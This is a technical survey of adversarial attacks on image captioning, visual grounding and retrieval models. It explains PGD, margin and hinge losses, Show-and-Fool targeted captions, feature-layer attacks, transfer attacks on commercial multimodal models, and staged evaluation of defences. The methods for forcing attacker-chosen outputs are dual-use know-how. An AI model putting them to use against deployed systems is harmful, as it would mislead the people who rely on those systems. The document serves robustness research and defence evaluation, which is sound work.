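# Adversarial attacks and defences for image captioning, visual grounding and image-text retrieval

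## The attack problem and three kinds of output

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to a model's input that makes the model fail. Most of what researchers know about such attacks comes from image classifiers, networks which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that slightly altering a picture could change its label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, got the Inception v3 network to misclassify images by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

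Vision-language models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, as image classifiers are. They take an image, a text or both as input. Captioning models write a sentence, grounding models draw a box, and retrieval models rank a collection of items. Attack methods for classifiers carry over almost unchanged, except that the attacker must choose a different quantity to maximise, and a sentence or a ranking can be wrong in more ways than a label can.

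### The attack on a classifier

A classifier with parameters $\theta$ computes one score, or logit, per class for an image $x$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the most probable class is the prediction. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$. An attacker leaves $\theta$ unchanged and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image to raise $L$.

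The perturbation budget $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, it usually limits the change to each pixel value to some $\varepsilon$, but not the number of pixels changed. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, commonly use 8/255. Work on vision-language models often uses 2/255, which is two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. For text, the budget limits the number of words replaced, often to one. These limits are meant to keep changes too small for a person to notice, though Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance measures human perception perfectly.

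Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$ it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)\Big]$$

The part in brackets is the inner maximisation, the search for the permitted change that most increases the loss on one example. The defender adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the average of this maximised loss over the training data. Adversarial training follows the formula directly by attacking each training image, then taking an ordinary training step on the attacked version.

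Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

The gradient shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign and moves each value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any change that exceeds the budget. A typical run on CIFAR-10 takes ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255.

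Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around the same image and found many distinct local maxima with nearly the same loss. This suggests that PGD is unlikely to get stuck in a poor maximum, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained on PGD attacks, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried.

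### Why the attack climbs a smooth loss

The attacker wants the model's prediction to be wrong. A loss that measures this directly is 0 while the prediction is correct and 1 once it is wrong, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to step in. Attacks use cross-entropy instead because it changes gradually as the image changes. With base-2 logarithms, cross-entropy is also never below the zero-one loss, since a wrong prediction leaves the correct class with at most half the probability and therefore a loss of at least 1.

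An upper bound is a useful objective for ordinary training because lowering it far enough forces down the quantity it bounds. An attacker raises the bound instead, which does not guarantee that the quantity rises.

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss an available error, as an example in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) shows. Suppose there are ten classes and the budget allows two outcomes. In outcome A, the correct class has probability 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. In outcome B, the correct class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51. Only B is an error, but the loss is 3.18 bits in A and 1.03 bits in B, so the attacker picks A and the classifier still gets the image right. Robey and colleagues conclude that training on such attacks also fails to guarantee robustness, and *Algorithms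 for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats this conclusion.

They fix this by maximising a margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The margin is smooth, and it is positive exactly when the wrong class scores higher. The attack runs one search per wrong class and keeps the best result.

In practice, the choice of loss matters somewhat for measuring robustness and much less for training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with ten-step PGD kept 46.7% accuracy against ten-step PGD and 43.6% against ten steps of the margin attack, although the margin attack also runs nine searches where PGD runs one. To compare training methods, Robey and colleagues tested networks trained on each attack against APGD, a version of PGD with automatic step sizes. At its best checkpoint, the network trained on margin attacks scored 44.3%, and the one trained on PGD scored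 44.4%. The margin-trained network kept more of its robustness to the end of training (44.1% against 42.6%). A loss without a guarantee can evidently still train a competitive classifier, so designing a new loss for every task may not be necessary.

A badly chosen loss can also make an attack fail for a numerical reason. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020), Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded 100% of the time on two small CIFAR-10 networks when its objective used the raw logits. When the objective used the softmax output or the cross-entropy instead, success fell to 88.62% on one network and 93.41% on the other. Logits vary roughly linearly with the input, while the loss can vary exponentially, so for a confident prediction both the loss and its gradient can shrink to almost zero.

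For tasks other than classification, an attacker must check that raising the chosen loss causes the failure that the task's metric measures.

### One photograph, three tasks

*CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) includes a photograph of a horned cow with long hair over its face, along with sentences that people wrote about it. Given this photograph, a captioning model writes a sentence one word at a time, choosing each word based on the image and the preceding words. It might produce "A cow is standing in a field", which is also what one of the people wrote.

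A visual grounding model receives the photograph and a phrase, such as "the cow's horns", and returns a rectangle around the thing the phrase names. An image-text retrieval model receives a query and ranks a gallery. It should rank this photograph near the top of thousands when given the sentence about the cow, and rank matching sentences near the top when given the photograph. Gan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Language Pre-training*, class retrieval as a task where the model selects from a given list and captioning as one where it has to generate the output. In that respect, retrieval is closer to classification than captioning is.

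**CIDEr** is the usual score for captions. It compares the sequences of one to four words in a generated caption with those in several human-written reference captions, five per image in the COCO dataset. Sequences that are rarer across the dataset get more weight, so "cow" counts far more than "a", which has almost no weight. The score is the cosine similarity between the generated caption's weights and each reference's weights, averaged over the references and the four sequence lengths.

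For example, the caption might be "a cow in a field" and the only reference "a cow on the grass". If "cow" occurs in the references of one image in 100, and "field" and "grass" in one in 20 each, their weights are about 4.6, 3.0 and 3.0. If we ignore "a", "in", "on" and "the", the similarity for single words is 0.70. The similarity for sequences of three and four words is zero because the sentences share none.

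Most papers report CIDEr-D, a version that adds a penalty for differences in length and multiplies the score by ten, so a perfect match scores 10. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) collected one extra human caption per test image and scored it against the other five. The human captions got 0.854. Papers tend to multiply the score by 100, which makes the human result 85.4. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a much higher score of 133.3 for the captioning model BLIP, though on different test images.

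A metric on which a model scores 50% higher than people measures how typical a caption is as well as whether it is true. Another person captioned the same cow "This horned creature is getting his picture taken", which is accurate enough but shares few word sequences with the other captions. An attack that produced this sentence would lower CIDEr without making the caption false.

**IoU** (intersection over union) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a grounding answer usually counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5. If a box of 100 by 100 pixels moves sideways by 25 pixels, its IoU with its old position is 0.6, which still counts as correct. If it moves by 50 pixels, the IoU is 0.33. An attack therefore has to move this box sideways by about a third of its width before the answer counts as wrong.

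**R@k** (recall at k) is the share of queries for which a correct item appears among the first k results. If four queries have their first correct item at ranks 1, 3, 7 and 12, R@1 is 25%, R@5 is 50% and R@10 is 75%. The order of the wrong items among themselves does not affect R@k.

### The losses behind the outputs

Captioning models learn from the language-modelling loss. It is the negative log-probability of a reference caption, summed word by word:

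$$L_{\mathrm{LM}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, I)$$

where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $I$ the image. This loss can rise a long way with no visible effect. Suppose that a model gives each of the seven words of "A cow is standing in a field" a probability of 0.9, and an attack brings every one of them down to 0.51. The loss climbs from 1.06 to 6.80 in base-2 logarithms. A model that always writes the most probable word still produces the same caption.

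Retrieval models learn from a contrastive loss. For a batch of $N$ matching pairs of images $I_i$ and texts $T_i$, with $S$ for the similarity of an image and a text, the image side of the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(S(I_i,T_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(S(I_i,T_j)/\tau)}$$

A second term does the same from the text side, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates close competitors. This loss is the classifier's cross-entropy with the $N$ texts of the batch in place of the classes, so it has the same problem as the classifier's. It also has a new problem, because it compares a pair only with its batch, while R@k compares it with the whole gallery.

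Attackers often ignore the competing items and only lower the similarity of the matching pair. Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024) do this in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships* for one of the models on which they test multimodal adversarial training, a defence that trains on altered images and texts. But if the similarity falls from 0.35 to 0.30 and the best wrong item is at 0.25, the correct item still ranks first.

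The matching loss comes from a yes-or-no classifier that predicts whether an image and a text go together. It is the negative log of the probability that the classifier assigns to the right answer.

Grounding models that output coordinates usually learn from the distance between the predicted box and the true one. Other grounding models have no box term in their loss. Waseda and colleagues, for example, fine-tune ALBEF for grounding with the same sum of contrastive and matching losses that they use for retrieval, so an attacker who raises that sum is not guaranteed to move the box.

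| Task | Output | Usual training loss | Metric | What counts as failure | Inputs an attacker can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | A sentence | Language-modelling loss | CIDEr | A lower score, or the appearance of a sentence or word that the attacker chose | Image |
| Visual grounding | A box | Distance between boxes, or contrastive plus matching loss | Accuracy at IoU above 0.5 | IoU with the true box of 0.5 or less | Image and phrase |
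| Image-text retrieval | A ranking of the gallery | Contrastive loss, often plus matching loss | R@k | No correct item among the first k | Query, gallery item or both |

CLIP is one of three models that recur in the experiments. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into embeddings, or vectors in a shared space. It compares an image with a text by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and ranks a gallery by that similarity alone.

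ALBEF also starts with separate image and text encoders, then passes their outputs to a joint encoder that processes image and text together and produces a matching score. For retrieval, it picks a shortlist using the similarity between the separate encoders' outputs, which is quick to compute, then ranks the shortlist by matching score. An attacker can therefore target either stage.

BLIP also has separate encoders and a joint one. It can generate text too, so the captioning experiments tend to use it.

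### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attack, such as PGD run directly on the victim model, uses the victim's own gradients. Carlini and Wagner justify assuming this access by arguing that an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute and attack that instead. In such a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered input on the substitute, or surrogate, and then tries it on the victim.

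Attack success rates differ greatly between the white-box and transfer settings. Lu and colleagues used ALBEF's gradients to alter photographs by at most 2/255 and captions by one word, then measured how often the attack made the first result in a caption search wrong. It succeeded 97.2% of the time against ALBEF itself, 45.4% against TCL, which has the same architecture but different pre-training objectives, and 33.4% against a version of CLIP. A model that seems safe under transfer attacks may therefore only have been tested with a poor surrogate. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against the strongest white-box attack and more than 64% accurate against transfer attacks.

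Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, while a targeted attack seeks one output chosen in advance. On a classifier, targeted attacks can be combined into an untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner note that one can run a targeted attack on every wrong class and keep the result closest to the original image. The margin attack of Robey and colleagues works in much the same way, with nine searches per image on CIFAR-10. A retrieval gallery is also a finite list of possible outputs, though a long one.

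A captioning model has too many possible outputs to list, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{28}$ strings of seven words. Most are gibberish, but a fair number of the others are true of the photograph, so an attacker who only wants a wrong caption must first define "wrong". If the attacker wants a particular caption, the loss is easy to write down, because the goal is to raise that sentence's probability.

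## Forcing a captioning model to produce a chosen sentence or word

*Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Show-and-Fool, an attack that makes a captioning model output whatever sentence the attacker chooses. Its target, the 2015 model Show-and-Tell, is long out of date, but attacks on the multimodal models of 2026 still use the same loss.

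Show-and-Tell joins two networks. Inception-v3, an image classifier, is used here to turn the picture into a vector of features. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, takes in these features once, at the start, and then generates the caption one word at a time. At every step it computes one logit for each word in its vocabulary.

Show-and-Fool looks for the change $\delta$ to the image $I$ that minimises

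$$c\cdot \ell(I+\delta)+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal, and the second term is the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. This term penalises larger changes instead of setting a fixed limit on them as PGD does, and $c$ sets the weight of success relative to that penalty. The attack starts at $c=1$, multiplies $c$ by ten until the attack succeeds, and then tries values in between to find a smaller change that still works.

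### Two losses for a target sentence

Let the target sentence be $S_1,\dots,S_n$, where $S_n$ is a marker that ends the caption. The log-probability loss is the language-modelling loss with this sentence in place of a reference caption:

$$\ell_{\log}=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(S_t\mid S_1,\dots,S_{t-1},I+\delta)$$

The attacker lowers it, just as ordinary training does, but by adjusting the image instead of the model.

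To compute the loss, the attacker feeds the network the target's preceding words at each step, regardless of what the network would have written. This is called **teacher forcing**, and captioning models learn the same way. Without it, the gradient would have to pass through the choice of each word, which is discrete and so has no useful gradient.

Chen and colleagues then try to simplify the loss. If $z_t^{(k)}$ is the logit of word $k$ at position $t$, the log-probability of the target word is

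$$\log P(S_t\mid\cdot)=z_t^{(S_t)}-\log\sum_{k}\exp z_t^{(k)}$$

They call the second term, the softmax normaliser, a constant, which would leave only the target words' logits to maximise. But the normaliser contains the logits of all the words, and these change with the image and the preceding words. Suppose an attack raises the target word's logit from 2 to 5 and its only rival's from 3 to 7. The target's probability then falls from 0.27 to 0.12. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, also point out that the normaliser depends on the perturbation.

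The mistake does no harm to the loss that Show-and-Fool mainly uses, a hinge loss on the difference between two logits:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{hinge}}=\sum_{t}\max\Big\{-\kappa,\ \max_{k\neq S_t} z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\}$$

Both logits at a position share the same normaliser, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Each term is the highest logit among the other words minus the target word's logit. This is the targeted version of the classifier margin that Robey and colleagues use, applied once per word. Once the target word's logit exceeds all others by more than $\kappa$, its term stays at $-\kappa$ and its gradient is zero, so the search can focus on the remaining words. In most of the experiments, $\kappa$ is 1.

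### What the hinge loss guarantees

A greedy decoder always writes the word with the highest logit. If every target word ranks first given the preceding target words, a greedy decoder outputs exactly the target sentence. The proof is by induction:

- **First word:** nothing precedes it, so the decoder sees what it would see under teacher forcing. The first target word ranks first, and the decoder writes it.
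- **Each later word:** suppose the decoder has written the target's first $t-1$ words. Its input is then the same as under teacher forcing, so the logits are the same too. The target's word $t$ ranks first, and the decoder writes it.

The last step of the induction is the end marker, without which the decoder would continue generating words after the target sentence. The hinge loss as printed in the paper ends one position before this marker, so strictly it guarantees only that the caption begins with the target.

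Chen and colleagues start from a more demanding goal, which is to make the target the most probable of all possible captions. The induction does not prove this. Suppose the first word is "a" with probability 0.6 or "one" with probability 0.4. After "a", the most likely word is "cat" at 0.4, and after "one" it is "dog" at 0.9. A greedy decoder outputs "a cat", which has probability 0.24, although "one dog" has 0.36. A decoder that keeps several unfinished sentences at a time would find "one dog". Show-and-Tell evidently used such a decoder in these experiments, since the paper prints its three best captions for each image. The guarantee therefore does not strictly cover the experiments, but the success rates do not depend on it because they come from the captions the model generated.

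The log-probability loss is sometimes low enough to prove that the target is the most probable caption. The probabilities of all captions add up to at most 1, so a caption with a probability above one half must be the most probable. This corresponds to a loss below 1 in base-2 logarithms.

### A three-word example

Take the target "a dog sleeps", a vocabulary of four words and these invented logits, and leave out the end marker:

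| Position | Preceding words | "a" | "cat" | "dog" | "sleeps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | a dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The probabilities of the three target words are 0.83, 0.24 and 0.81. In base-2 logarithms they contribute 0.27, 2.08 and 0.30 to the log-probability loss, which totals 2.65. The rivals' leads are $-2$, $1$ and $-2$. With $\kappa=1$ the terms of the hinge loss are $-1$, $1$ and $-1$, so the loss is $-1$.

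Here a greedy decoder would choose the wrong second word and write "a cat". A negative hinge loss therefore doesn't prove that the attack succeeded, because the negative terms from target words that already score highest can outweigh the positive term from one that doesn't. With three words and $\kappa=1$, only a loss below $-2$ rules this out.

Now suppose the attack raises the logit of "dog" at position 2 from 2 to 4 and changes nothing else. The hinge loss falls to $-3$, its minimum, and the decoder writes the target. The log-probability loss falls to 1.09, and minimising it further would keep raising the probabilities of all three words. The sentence has a probability of 0.47, slightly too low to guarantee that it is the most probable sentence, which would take a probability above 0.5.

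### Asking only for keywords

An attacker may not care about the exact sentence as long as it contains certain words. For keywords $K_1,\dots,K_M$, Show-and-Fool uses

$$\ell_{\mathrm{key}}=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ \min_{t}\ \max\Big\{-\kappa,\ \max_{k\neq K_j} z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(K_j)}\Big\}$$

The minimum over positions selects the place in the caption where the keyword is closest to ranking first. The attack raises the keyword's rank at that position and ignores the others, since the keyword only needs to appear once.

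Teacher forcing needs a sentence to feed in, but a keyword attack has no target sentence, so it starts with the caption the model wrote for the unaltered image. After every five optimisation steps, the attack has the model caption the altered image and feeds in that caption instead. This update matters because a keyword that ranks first after "a cake that" will appear only if the model still begins its caption with those words.

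Two keywords can also compete for one position. Suppose the keywords are "cat" and "dog", the current caption is "a cat sleeps", and the logits are those in the table, with the third row unchanged. "Cat" already ranks first at position 2, so its term is $-1$. "Dog" trails by 2, 1 and 3 at the three positions, so its minimum is also at position 2, where it could appear only by replacing "cat". To prevent this, Chen and colleagues add a gate that replaces the term for "dog" with a very large number wherever another keyword ranks first. The minimum then moves to position 1, where "dog" trails by 2.

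The model captioned a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee" when the keywords were "dog", "cat" and "frisbee".

### How often it worked

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from the COCO validation set. The target for each was the caption that Show-and-Tell had generated for another validation image, so every target was a sentence the model could produce. An exact-caption attack counted as successful if the output matched the target word for word, and a keyword attack if the output contained all the keywords.

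| Target | Hinge loss: success | Average change | Log-probability loss: success | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 2.21 | 95.4% | 1.86 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.59 | 99.2% | 1.31 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.36 | 96.9% | 2.02 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.63 | 95.7% | 2.12 |

The change for each image is the square root of the summed squared differences in pixel values, which run from $-1$ to $1$, and the reported figure is the average over successful attacks. If the images had Inception-v3's usual size of 299 by 299 pixels, a change of 2.21 typically shifts each pixel value by about half a step on a 255-step brightness scale. This is very small for an attack that can make the model caption a stop sign as "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed."

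The specially designed hinge loss hardly did better than the log-probability loss used to train the model, and it needed larger changes in all four experiments. Chen and colleagues still recommend it for testing captioners in general, because the slope of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which vanishes near 0 and 1. However, the log-probability loss uses the logarithm of $p$, and the slope of $-\log p$ with respect to the target word's logit is $p-1$. While the target word is still improbable, this is close to $-1$, as steep as the hinge loss. The vanishing gradients that hamper some attacks on classifiers arise when the attacker tries to change a very confident prediction by raising its loss. An attacker who lowers the loss of an improbable word starts where the gradient is large.

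The altered images also had some effect on a second captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell, but only with far larger changes (about 22 on the same scale) and $\kappa$ raised to 10. Instead of requiring an exact match, Chen and colleagues used BLEU-4, which scores overlap in sequences of up to four words. The second model's captions scored 0.245 against the targets. The two models' captions for the same unaltered image scored 0.352 against each other, which is roughly the best score one could expect.

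### Some words fixed, the others free

Xu and colleagues study a goal between the full sentence and the loose keyword. Their attacker fixes certain words at certain positions and leaves the other positions free. The probability of such a partial caption is a sum over every way to fill the free positions:

$$P(S_{\mathrm{fixed}}\mid I+\delta)=\sum_{S_{\mathrm{free}}}P(S_{\mathrm{fixed}},S_{\mathrm{free}}\mid I+\delta)$$

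With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and three free positions, this sum has $10^{12}$ terms. Xu and colleagues treat the free words as latent variables and give two ways to infer them.

Their first method is generalised expectation maximisation (GEM). It estimates which words are likely at the free positions for the current image, keeps the best three per position, alters the image to make the fixed words more probable on average over these fillings, and repeats. The second is a structural support vector machine. It fills the free positions with the model's most likely words, searches for the strongest rival caption and widens the gap in log-probability between the two complete sentences. This comes closer than word-by-word margins to making the target caption more probable than every other caption, but the method still builds the rival caption word by word and can miss the strongest rival.

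GEM forced Show-Attend-and-Tell to produce complete chosen captions in 99.3% of 5,000 attempts. Its success rate fell to 91.5%, 75.9% and 56.0% with one, two and three free words, respectively. The second method's rate fell from 98.1% to 75.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to the uncertainty that each free word passes on to later words.

But a partial caption cannot be a harder target than the complete one, because Xu and colleagues made the partial captions by blanking out words in the complete ones. Any image that produces the complete caption also satisfies the partial one, so an attacker could fill in the blanks with the original words and succeed 99% of the time. The decline therefore reflects a worse search and is not evidence about the model's robustness. A loss that describes the goal more faithfully can still be harder to optimise than a narrower one.

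Xu and colleagues also reran Show-and-Fool and got much lower success rates than Chen and colleagues. On complete captions, the hinge loss succeeded 65.9% of the time, maximising the logits alone 52.3%, and GEM 71.3%. They used a single weight between success and image change, whereas Chen and colleagues searched for a suitable weight for every image. GEM's success on Show-Attend-and-Tell ranged from 99.6% to 1.2% depending on this weight. The rerun supports keeping the normaliser or using a margin, but it is weak evidence that GEM is the stronger attack.

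Some sentences seem impossible to force, whichever loss the attack uses. In a small test by Xu and colleagues, only one of three captioners produced a passive sentence, and none produced a relative clause. The training captions contained few such sentences.

### The task or the layer

Fooling the image classifier that a captioner relies on was usually not enough to control the caption in tests by Chen and colleagues. They attacked 800 ImageNet photographs with two standard methods, Carlini and Wagner's and an iterative gradient-sign method similar to PGD. Both made Inception-v3 output the chosen label every time, but the caption matched the target in only 22.4% of cases for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 34.5% for the gradient-sign method.

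The test for success was looser than before, too. If the target label was "broccoli", a caption mentioning a vegetable or food also counted. Chen and colleagues conclude that captioners are inherently harder to attack than classifiers and need attacks designed for them.

The two experiments differ in more than the loss, though. The photographs came from ImageNet instead of COCO, on which the captioner had trained. The targets were ImageNet labels that needed only one word in common with the captioner's vocabulary, whereas the earlier targets were captions the model had generated. The classifier attacks also targeted the network's last layer, which outputs class scores, but the captioner takes its features from earlier in the network. An attack can therefore change the winning class while leaving much of what the captioner receives unchanged.

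*Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) attacks the internal layer. The attacker chooses a target image instead of a target sentence and trains a network to generate a perturbation that brings the source image's internal features close to the target image's. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of features. It involves no words, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the language network. The attack succeeds if the captioner gives the altered image the same caption as the target image.

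On Show-and-Tell with Inception-v3, the captions matched exactly in 64.1% of cases at the largest perturbation limit. That is about twice the success rate of the better of the two classifier attacks, under a much stricter test. (The paper's comparison with Show-and-Fool lists 66.7% instead, which is its result for Show-Attend-and-Tell.) So a loss that contains no words can control a caption, and the classifier attacks probably failed in large part because they targeted the wrong layer.

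The comparison can't show how much the choice of layer matters, because the images and the limits differ again, and so does the kind of target. The features of a whole image describe a scene, while a label names one thing in it, so the richer target may account for some of the gain. A proper test would vary only the layer and keep the attacked images, the limit and the target images the same.

The caption loss still has a clear advantage when the attacker wants an exact sentence. At their two smallest perturbation limits, Aafaq and colleagues got exact matches in 31.9% and 47.7% of cases, with average image changes of 1.76 and 2.95. Show-and-Fool got 95.8% with an average change of 2.21. It also used the language network's gradients and optimised each image separately, so the loss does not explain the whole difference.

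### Targeted captions on current models

General multimodal models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a large language model, now do most captioning. An attacker with access to the gradients can still use the old loss against some of them. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder, with three target captions for each of only 25 COCO images. Nearly all the attacks succeeded at 4/255 and 8/255. The same attack mostly failed when they trained LLaVA on top of an encoder that had gone through large-scale adversarial training.

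Susceptibility also varies between models with ordinary encoders. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success rates above 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at its larger budgets and around 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

Attackers cannot get gradients from closed commercial models, so they have to rely on transfer, and these attacks mostly do not use a caption loss. *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a perturbation generator on several CLIP encoders to bring an image's embedding close to that of a target image. With the larger of its two controller models, it reports targeted success between 58.6% and 67.7% on five commercial models, at a fairly large budget of 16/255. The resulting captions do not match the intended ones exactly, and the average similarity score between them was between 0.23 and 0.28.

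If an attack doesn't have to produce the exact target caption, someone has to decide what counts as close enough. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) uses GPT-4 to sort the results into full successes, captions that are wrong but miss the target, and failures. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports separate rates for fooling the model and reaching the target, and the two can differ widely. One transfer attack fooled the model UniDiffuser on 73.3% of images but reached the chosen target on only 23.1%.

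*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) gives the most direct recent comparison between a loss on words and a loss on internal features. It compares two attacks on the open model Qwen3-VL. The first is a teacher-forced attack that made the model name a chosen object, such as a cat in a photograph of a dog. The second brings each visual token, the vector the language model receives for one patch of the image, close to the matching token of a target image. Both attacks had full access to the model and the same budgets.

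An attack counted as successful if the model, in separate conversations, named the new object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the original one was. The teacher-forced attack succeeded on about 24% of 469 image pairs at both 4/255 and 16/255, while the token attack's success rate rose from 38.2% to 72%. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to judge all the answers and did not check its judgements against human ones.

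The teacher-forced attack did better only on the question it was optimised for. Its loss rewards the answer "cat" to that question but doesn't penalise recognising the dog, so the model often went on to confirm that there was a dog in the picture.

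## Making a caption wrong in any way, and training against it

An attack that only has to make the caption wrong usually works by making a reference caption less probable, because, unlike Show-and-Fool, it has no target sentence.

Let $C$ be the set of all sentences that are true of an image $I$. The attacker would like to maximise

$$-\log\sum_{s\in C}P(s\mid I+\delta)$$

which grows as the true captions lose probability between them. Nobody can list $C$, so the attack maximises the language-modelling loss $-\log P(r\mid I+\delta)$ of one reference $r$. Since $r$ is only one of the sentences in $C$, its loss is never below the quantity the attacker cares about. The attacker is therefore raising an upper bound, as with a classifier's cross-entropy, and the quantity under the bound need not move.

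### One photograph with five references

Suppose a photograph shows a red bus in a city, and an attack lowers the probability that a captioning model gives to the first of the photograph's five reference captions. The probabilities in this example are invented, and are much higher than a real model would give to whole sentences.

| Caption | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A red bus drives down a city street | 0.20 | 0.001 |
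| A bus on a busy road | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| A double-decker bus passes some shops | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A large red bus in traffic | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| People watch a red bus go by | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All other true captions together | 0.49 | 0.459 |
| All false captions together | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The loss on the first reference rises from 2.3 to 10.0 bits. But the true captions together still have 90% of the probability, and the second reference is now the most probable sentence. CIDEr compares the generated caption with all five references, so the score may hardly change.

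Changing a single word can have the same effect without making the caption wrong. If the probability of "A" as the first word falls from 0.9 to 0.001, the loss rises by almost 10 bits, but the model may just write "The red bus drives down a city street" instead.

Adding up the losses of all five references doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one perturbation lowers the probability of four references to $2^{-40}$ and leaves the fifth at one quarter, while another lowers all five to $2^{-30}$. Maximising the total loss selects the first (162 bits against 150), although the model may well still produce the fifth reference.

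### Attacking the references one by one

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, attack the references separately and score the model's actual caption after each attempt. They test LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another model that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model. The procedure has three stages:

1. Run 100 steps of APGD against each of the five references in turn. These runs use half precision, which stores numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. This is cheaper, but small gradients lose accuracy.
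2. After each run, compute CIDEr against all five references. Stop attacking an image once its score is below 10 on COCO, or below 2 on Flickr30k, a second collection of captioned photographs. Both cut-offs are less than a tenth of LLaVA's normal score.
3. Attack the remaining images again at single precision (32 bits). Use the reference that gave the lowest score so far, and start from the perturbation found for it.

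In an earlier evaluation, two of the same researchers attacked each image only once, at single precision. On 200 COCO images, the staged attack took 40 minutes on average instead of more than five hours, because it ran the heavier computation only on images where the lighter attacks had failed. It also lowered the scores much further.

Malik and colleagues made a similar comparison on LLaVA in 2026 with a larger budget. They ran only one attack, which used one reference at half precision. They tested Schlarmann and colleagues' defence, FARE, and AdvXLCLIP-L, an image encoder adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of images and texts.

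| Model and image encoder | Budget | CIDEr, single attack | CIDEr, staged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, ordinary CLIP | 4/255 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE | 2/255 | 67.9 | 30.4 |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE | 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| LLaVA, ordinary CLIP | 8/255 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA, FARE | 8/255 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| LLaVA, AdvXLCLIP-L | 8/255 | 81.0 | 53.1 |

An undefended model fails under either attack, but testing with only the single attack can make a defence look far better than it is. OpenFlamingo with FARE scores 74.1 on unaltered COCO images. The defence seems to almost solve the problem when tested with the single attack at 2/255, but the staged attack removes more than half of that score.

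The single attack can also understate the gap between two defences. On LLaVA, the staged attack lowered each robust encoder's score by about 30 points more than the single attack did. That drop was 63% of FARE's score under the single attack and 34% of AdvXLCLIP-L's.

Higher precision cannot explain the difference on OpenFlamingo, since the single attack already ran at single precision. The extra references probably matter more, but some of the improvement may come from the staged attack making several attempts at each image. Attacking the same reference five times from different random starting points would show how much.

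The procedure stops when CIDEr is low, so a true but unusual caption, like the one about the "horned creature", can also count as a success.

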